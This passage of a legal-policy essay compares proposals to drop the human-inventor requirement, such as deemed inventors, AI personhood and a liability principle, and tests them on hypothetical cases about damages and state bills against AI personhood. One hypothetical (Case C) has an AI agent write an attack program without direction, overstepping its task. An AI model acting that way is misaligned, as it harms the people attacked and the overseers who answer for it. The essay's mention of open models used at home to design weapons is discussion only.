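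Open-weight models are harder to regulate because their developers rarely learn of incidents they could report and cannot withdraw copies already on other people's computers. The major AI statutes do not exempt the most powerful open models, but their thresholds leave out many smaller ones. The institute's model in Case B designs only organisms, so it would probably not count as a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, however dangerous its output.

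This leaves regulators little time. AISI found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI also found that leaving hazardous material out of the training data made open protein-design models safer, but the protection did not necessarily last after further training.

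Someone who runs an open model at home to design a weapon can still be guilty of developing one, but they are hard to find before they use the weapon. They have no developer watching their requests, no responsible official and no reason to apply for a patent. If they make the weapon from ordinary supplies, they may never place an order that anyone screens.

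## How liability would shift without the human requirement

Dropping the human-inventor requirement would not affect someone who designs a weapon at home and never deals with a patent office, but it would let companies honestly patent designs that no human conceived. Lawyers have proposed several rules to replace the requirement, mostly to settle who should own such inventions. A few of the proposals also connect inventorship with responsibility for harm.

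### Five replacement rules

Abbott asked the US Senate subcommittee to let applicants name an AI system as the inventor and to give the patent to the system's owner. South Africa's DABUS patent already names the machine as inventor and belongs to its owner, Thaler. Abbott thinks naming the AI would tell the public how an invention came about and stop people from taking credit for ingenuity they did not show. He does not want to reward the machine, which he says has no interests. If the system's owner, programmer and user are different parties, they could agree by contract on who gets the patent.

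Bayındır and Danaher (2025), in *Why We Should Recognize AI as an Inventor*, also want the law to recognise AI inventors while people and companies still own the patents. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that AI is just code and that governments do not issue patents to electron microscopes for helping an inventor. That is a fair objection to rewarding a machine, but neither proposal would do so. A more serious problem is that the owner of an AI system may be hard to identify, or may be a software company that never worked on the invention.

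Another option is to let applicants leave the inventor's name blank. Abbott reports that Israel and Austria do not require applicants to list an inventor, and that Thaler's side argued for a similar solution in the UK Supreme Court. But an applicant normally gets the right to a patent from the inventor, so a law without inventors needs another basis for ownership.

An imputation rule would keep a human name on the form by treating a chosen person or company as the inventor. Its supporters disagree about whom to choose. In a response published by the law firm Wiggin (2021), Professor Barber suggests the human who recognises the AI's output as an excellent idea, or the person who directs what the AI produces. *The recognition pathway*, an article about inventions that combine AI with the gene-editing technique CRISPR, also relies on human recognition. Abbott would accept a deemed inventor if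 the alternative were no patent, but he objects that this equates someone who simply asked a machine for an answer with a real inventor.

Lawmakers could also make the AI system a legal person that can own property and be sued. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay opposing AI personhood, recounts that in 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "a specific legal status for robots in the long run". *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a limited version, in which advanced AI systems would operate through purpose-bound entities in a two-tier corporate structure. Brensing argues that existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute some actions of autonomous systems to developers, operators or users. But according to Stanford Law School's *AI Inventorship and the Threshold “Line of Sight” Principle* (2021), experts advising the European Commission saw no current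 need for legal personality for AI, because courts could attribute even the harm done by fully autonomous technology to a natural person.

Finally, a law could protect AI output under a separate right that expires sooner than a patent. The nearest existing model is Britain's copyright in computer-generated works. Bayındır and Danaher suggest that the twenty-year patent term may be too long for inventions that AI helps to produce quickly, but they would shorten that term instead of creating a new right.

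Mukherjee and Chang object that a separate right "breaks the essential link between rights and responsibility", because it leaves unclear who must warn people about a dangerous product or recall it. They also expect it to flood markets with cheap protected output. Their first objection assumes that patent owners are now responsible for warnings and recalls. In the United States those duties mostly fall on whoever makes or sells the product, so a separate right would change very little about who has them.

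### Should only humans be inventors?

Blaszczyk's 2024 article *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* defends the human-inventor requirement on more than legal grounds. It describes a patent as a bargain between an inventor and society. A machine cannot be a party to that bargain because it is not a member of society and needs no incentive. Investment in new technology is growing even without patents for machine inventors.

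Blaszczyk also argues that the human inventor gives the patent monopoly its moral legitimacy. Blaszczyk concedes that the lone genius is largely a myth, because most inventions come from groups. But if the law abandoned the idea of a human inventor, the public might see patents as mere business monopolies. Blaszczyk is just as critical of compromises, and thinks the German ruling that let Thaler name himself saved the requirement "at a regrettable cost", since the named person need not have conceived anything.

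Some of the criticism applies only to Thaler, who has called DABUS a new species. Blaszczyk finds it ironic to argue that a machine is like a person but must work unpaid for its owner. Bayındır and Danaher avoid this problem because they do not claim that AI has any moral status.

Bayındır and Danaher give five reasons for recognising AI inventors. The first is that patentability depends on the invention, not on how people arrived at it. Congress wrote this into the US Patent Act in 1952 to abolish a test that had required a "flash of genius", although Abbott notes that the Federal Circuit now applies that provision only when deciding whether an invention is obvious. Bayındır and Danaher also think that refusing patents on AI-made inventions defeats the law's purpose of promoting innovation, encourages people to conceal AI's role, drives inventions into trade secrecy and discourages the use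 of AI in research.

One example of concealment involves the computer scientist John Koza, who has suggested that he and his team received patents for an AI's inventions after naming themselves as the inventors.

Blaszczyk explains better what the current statutes mean. The policy question is harder, because it depends on whether companies would develop AI inventions without patents, and neither article measures this. The answer probably varies by industry. Abbott points out that most of the cost of a new drug comes after the invention, in clinical trials, so a drug company may well abandon a compound that competitors could copy. A software firm would lose much less if competitors copied its invention.

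Responsibility for harm plays almost no part in this debate. Blaszczyk quotes Sun's remark that responsibility is central to human society, but only in a footnote. Bayındır and Danaher cite the literature on responsibility gaps as evidence that AI systems are unpredictable, but do not discuss who should pay when an AI's invention injures someone. Either side could win without changing the technician's position in Case A.

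### Making the liable person the inventor

Agunbiade connects inventorship with harm much more directly in *Submissions on the WIPO Conversation*, a response to a call for comments from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. Agunbiade observes that an AI system could not represent itself in court or pay damages if its invention hurt someone, and therefore argues that the inventor should be whoever a court would hold responsible if the invention caused an injury or infringed an existing patent. That party should also own the patent, even if they had little or nothing to do with the invention.

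Under Agunbiade's Liability Principle, "human being" includes companies, and the inventor could be the AI system's developer, an employer or whoever bought the system.

The principle is appealing because whoever must answer for an invention's harm also gets its benefit. It would often put a company with money on the public record instead of an employee. But it does not make anyone liable. The argument from the human name concludes that the inventor must answer for harm. Agunbiade reverses this by making the person who must answer for harm the inventor, so some other body of law has to identify that person first.

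It also has to do so before any harm has occurred. When the drug company in Case A files its patent application, it has not yet sent out a sample. If the company later sends out an untested sample, a court may hold it liable. If it licenses the patent to a manufacturer that sends out the sample, the manufacturer is the more likely defendant. Who counts as the compound's inventor would therefore depend on a business decision made after filing.

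Case C produces an even stranger result, because the criminal is the person most clearly responsible for the attack on the hospital. Agunbiade could reply that only harm from the invention's intended use counts. That would exclude the criminal, but the principle would then give the patent to the company that plans to make or sell the invention. This might be a reasonable way to choose an owner, but it has little to do with inventing.

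### Functional equivalence

Mukherjee and Chang propose that when reasonable record-keeping cannot separate a person's contribution from the AI's, the law should treat the two as equivalent and stop looking for the origin of the idea. They call this functional equivalence and offer it as a practical default, without claiming that machines deserve the same status as people.

For patents, the inventor would be the human who organised the AI-assisted discovery, checked the result and turned it into something that works. This person would have to explain how to reproduce the invention, not just point to a successful output, and tell the patent office about any material AI involvement. Copyright law would presume that the person who directed the work is its author if they keep records such as prompts and edits and certify that a human reviewed the final version. Clear evidence that the AI worked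 without meaningful human direction would defeat the presumption.

In Case A, the chemist entered a disease target and forwarded the top result, which is probably too little to qualify as an inventor. The inventors might instead be laboratory staff who made the compound and showed that it worked. They would be more useful witnesses for the technician than the chemist would be, because they handled the compound. But they might know nothing about its effect on the lungs, since they would only have needed to show that it acted on the disease target. In Case C, the analyst would not be an author, because the agent wrote the program without any direction to do so.

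Mukherjee and Chang treat liability separately. In high-risk fields, they suggest strict liability for developers and broader enterprise liability for deployers. Under enterprise liability, a company pays for harm arising from its operations even if nobody can trace the harm to a particular employee's mistake. They want to prevent what they call an enterprise responsibility gap, in which a company profits from an AI system's actions but escapes liability because the cause of the harm cannot be traced. For widespread smaller harms, they suggest no-fault schemes like the one that compensates Americans injured by vaccines.

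Strict liability would help the technician by removing the need to prove that the drug company was careless. Dropping the human-inventor requirement would not affect the claim, and a legislature could adopt strict liability without changing that requirement.

The proposal would reduce liability for companies that follow good practice in testing and monitoring. This rewards care, but if it lowers compensation as well as penalties, people injured by a careful company would have to bear part of the loss, which strict liability normally exists to prevent.

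### The three cases under each rule

The table shows how the five rules apply to the example cases, assuming that lawmakers change copyright in the same way as patents and otherwise leave the law unchanged. "Now" means current US law.

| Rule | Who holds rights | Who is answerable | Who is liable | Evidence gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | A: the drug company, if its patent survives. B: no patent. C: no copyright. | A: the chemist and the drug company. B: the contractor and the agricultural company. C: the security firm. | A: the drug company, if careless. B: the contractor, if careless. C: the criminal, and perhaps the security firm. | A: a human name that may be wrong. B and C: no public record. |
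| **The form names the AI, and its owner takes the right** | A: the software company by default. B: unclear, if anyone applies. C: the AI company by default. | A: the software company too. B and C: no change. | No change | A: gains a record of the AI's role, loses the chemist's name and oath. B: the same, if anyone applies. C: little change. |
| **The form names no inventor** | A: the drug company, if the law lets applicants own the patent. B: the agricultural company, if it applies. C: whoever the law chooses. | A: the drug company. B and C: no change. | No change | A: loses the chemist's name and oath. B and C: little change. |
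| **The law deems someone the inventor** | A: the drug company. B: the agricultural company, if it applies. C: probably the security firm. | A: no change. B: the scientist too, if anyone applies. C: the analyst too. | No change, unless the law also makes deemed inventors pay | A: the name is now legally correct, but still may not show who had the idea. B: gains a name, if anyone applies. C: little change. |
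| **The AI is a legal person** | A, B and C: possibly the AI itself | A, B and C: someone who represents the AI, too | A, B and C: possibly the AI too, and others may pay less | A, B and C: gains records, if AI persons must register and publish accounts |
| **AI output gets a separate, shorter right** | A: probably the drug company, for fewer years. B: the agricultural company, if it applies. C: whoever the law chooses. | A: the drug company. B and C: no change. | No change | A: gains a label showing that an AI made the design, loses the chemist's name and oath. B: gains the label, if anyone applies. C: little change. |

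Ownership would change most. Under Abbott's rule, the software company in Case A would own the patent on the compound by default, because the drug company only licenses the molecule generator. Drug companies would presumably refuse to use such a generator unless the licence gave them the patents.

The rule is harder to apply to Case B. The institute created the model, but the contractor downloaded it and ran it on its own computers, so each could claim to own the system that designed the microbe. If the contractor won, its contract would transfer the patent to the agricultural company. Under the other rules that do not make the AI a person, the agricultural company could take the right more directly. But none of these rules creates a patent until somebody applies, and both companies have chosen secrecy.

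Copyright needs no application, so in Case C a new rule could give the attack program an owner as soon as the agent wrote it. Abbott's approach would favour the AI company, while a rule that treated the analyst as the author would normally give the copyright to the security firm, as the analyst's employer. The owner could then demand that websites remove copies, but copyright law would still not require it to delete the program or store it safely.

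If an AI system were a legal person, it might own the patent or copyright unless the law said otherwise. Lawmakers would first have to decide what counts as the person. Thousands of people may be running copies of the institute's model at once, and it is not obvious whether the person would be the original model, the contractor's copy or the one run that produced the microbe.

Answerability would change less. If the patent in Case A named the molecule generator, the technician's lawyer would soon contact the software company, which has the system's logs. If the form named no inventor, or only labelled the compound as AI output, the lawyer would have to start by asking the drug company who had worked on it. In Case B, a deemed inventor would add a human contact if somebody applied for a patent. In Case C, the analyst would answer for the program as its legal author, although the firm's records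 would identify the analyst anyway. An AI with legal personhood would need somebody to act for it in court, which would give injured people another contact.

The loss of the oath in three rows is a drawback, because the chemist currently risks punishment for swearing to a belief they do not hold. Lawmakers could replace the oath with a sworn statement from the applicant about what the AI did, which would be more informative. Under a separate right, applicants would have no reason to hide their use of AI, but the AI's name and the prompts would be public only if the law required disclosure.

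Liability would mostly stay the same because courts look at what people and companies did. Abbott's rule could still affect it indirectly. If the software company owned the patent and used it to dictate how the drug company made the compound, the software company might become liable for controlling production, as the Tile Council did for its asbestos mortar.

### Could personhood let humans off?

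Of the five rules, only legal personhood creates a new defendant, so only it could directly take liability away from people and companies. Personhood alone would not necessarily do so, although *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* describes making AI systems legal persons as "eliminating any direct human responsibility" for how they operate. Companies are legal persons too, and an employee who carelessly injures someone can still be liable alongside the company. If the molecule generator in Case A became a legal person, the drug company could still be liable for sending out an untested sample.

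Human liability would shrink if the law also protected an AI system's owners, as it protects shareholders. Suppose the drug company set up an AI person to manage its research and send out samples, and gave it $50,000. If the technician lost $1 million and nobody else was careless, the technician could recover only 5% of it. Companies can already attempt something similar with a poorly funded subsidiary, but courts sometimes make the parent company pay. Compulsory insurance of $1 million would cover the technician's loss, even though the drug company would remain protected.

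If an AI system were a legal person but had no money, the technician might not recover full damages, even if the law did not protect the system's owners. In some American states, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury assigned 60% of the fault to the AI system and 40% to the drug company, the company would owe only 40% of the damages.

| | Drug company pays | AI system pays | Technician's unpaid loss |
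|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $400,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| The technician can recover everything from either | $950,000 | $50,000 | None |
| The drug company answers for the AI system as its agent | $1,000,000 | $0 | None |

A jury cannot currently assign fault to software. Giving AI systems legal personhood might let defendants get around California's AB 316, which stops them from blaming an AI system's autonomy but lets them argue that someone else shares the fault.

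The last row shows that personhood could also make companies pay more. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but Mukherjee and Chang point out that an AI system cannot be an employee or agent because it is not a person. If the law treated it as a person, the drug company might have to pay for the system's mistakes as well as its own.

Personhood would therefore reduce human liability only if it protected owners, or if the AI had its own share of the fault and nobody else had to pay that share. In the second case, the technician would lose whatever part of the share the AI couldn't pay. Lawmakers could also reduce liability without creating AI persons, for instance by capping damages.

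Acosta and Cuevas-Badallo reject personhood, propose governance tools, and outline two practical approaches that people have already tried. They list insurance and regulation among their subjects. Neither requires a new kind of legal person, because an insurer can cover the drug company and a regulator can require it to test compounds. A compensation fund would not require one either.

### Records, publication and blame

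Replacing the human-inventor requirement could still help injured people indirectly, by making it safe for companies to admit that an AI had the idea. Abbott would require patent applicants to disclose when an AI contributed to conception. He mainly wants to help patent offices judge whether an invention is obvious, but investigators could use the information too. If the file in Case A showed that no one at the drug company had conceived the compound, the technician's lawyer would know to ask whether anyone there had understood it.

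The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. An admission that nobody understood the compound would help the technician prove that sending it out untested was careless. A company worried about such lawsuits might keep incomplete records even if honesty no longer threatened its patent. A firm duty to disclose would do more to prevent this than removing the patent penalty for honesty.

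Bayındır and Danaher expect companies to publish more if they can patent AI inventions, because they would have less reason to keep them as trade secrets. That could help the woman in Case B, whose doctors might find a description of the microbe, but it would also put more hazardous instructions in public databases. The increase may not last if patent offices eventually ask, as Abbott thinks they should, whether an invention would be obvious to an AI system, not just to a skilled human. As AI systems improve, fewer inventions would pass that test, and he acknowledges that one day none might.

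The change could expose deemed inventors to unfair blame. Mukherjee and Chang's example of a moral crumple zone is a Tesla driver who was using the Autopilot driver-assistance system and pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash. That driver had a legal duty to watch the road, but a chemist whom the law deems to be the inventor of a compound may have had no duty to test it and no power to stop the shipment. Colleagues, journalists and jurors could still easily take the title of inventor as a sign of control. A statute that deems someone an inventor should therefore say that this is not evidence of fault.

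### Bills against AI personhood

Some American legislators want to rule out AI personhood before anyone adopts it, and Idaho and Utah already have laws against it. In Ohio, House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, marrying, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include any software that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving, so it would cover molecule generators as well as chatbots.

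The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to say that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill would hold users liable, and Meeker, a state budget analyst, notes that it also defines when a parent company, manufacturer or developer may be liable. If "user" covers an employee who types in a request, the chemist in Case A could be at greater risk of liability than under AB 316, which does not make anyone liable. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page showed the bill still in committee in April 2026, and it will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it.

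Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Such a law would stop defendants from blaming the machine for crimes they intended. It would not have made anyone guilty over the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, because prosecutors would still have had to prove what a human knew or wanted.

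These bills would not affect Abbott's proposal much, because he does not want AI systems to be persons or own anything. States also cannot change who counts as an inventor, since federal law governs patents. However, Ohio's ban on AI systems leading businesses might obstruct a corporate structure like the one Brensing proposes.

### Reform in Japan

Britain consulted on AI inventorship and decided in 2022 not to change its patent law. Japan has moved closer to considering a change. After its Intellectual Property High Court left the question to the legislature, the government published a strategy in June 2025 that did not rule out AI inventors. According to Yabe, the strategy discusses whether recognition could depend on an AI system's ability to set an agenda, select solutions and evaluate how well they work. An expert subcommittee on the patent system planned to examine what would happen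 if Japan recognised AI inventors.

The Japanese strategy also lists people who might qualify as inventors when an AI is involved, including those who choose its training data or fine-tune it, write its prompts, or review its output. In Case A, the first group works for the software company, and the chemist wrote the prompt. Nobody really reviewed the output. If Japan made review a condition of inventorship, the drug company would have a reason to assign someone to examine the compound before applying for a patent, but that person would look for lung damage only if the law defined review to include safety.
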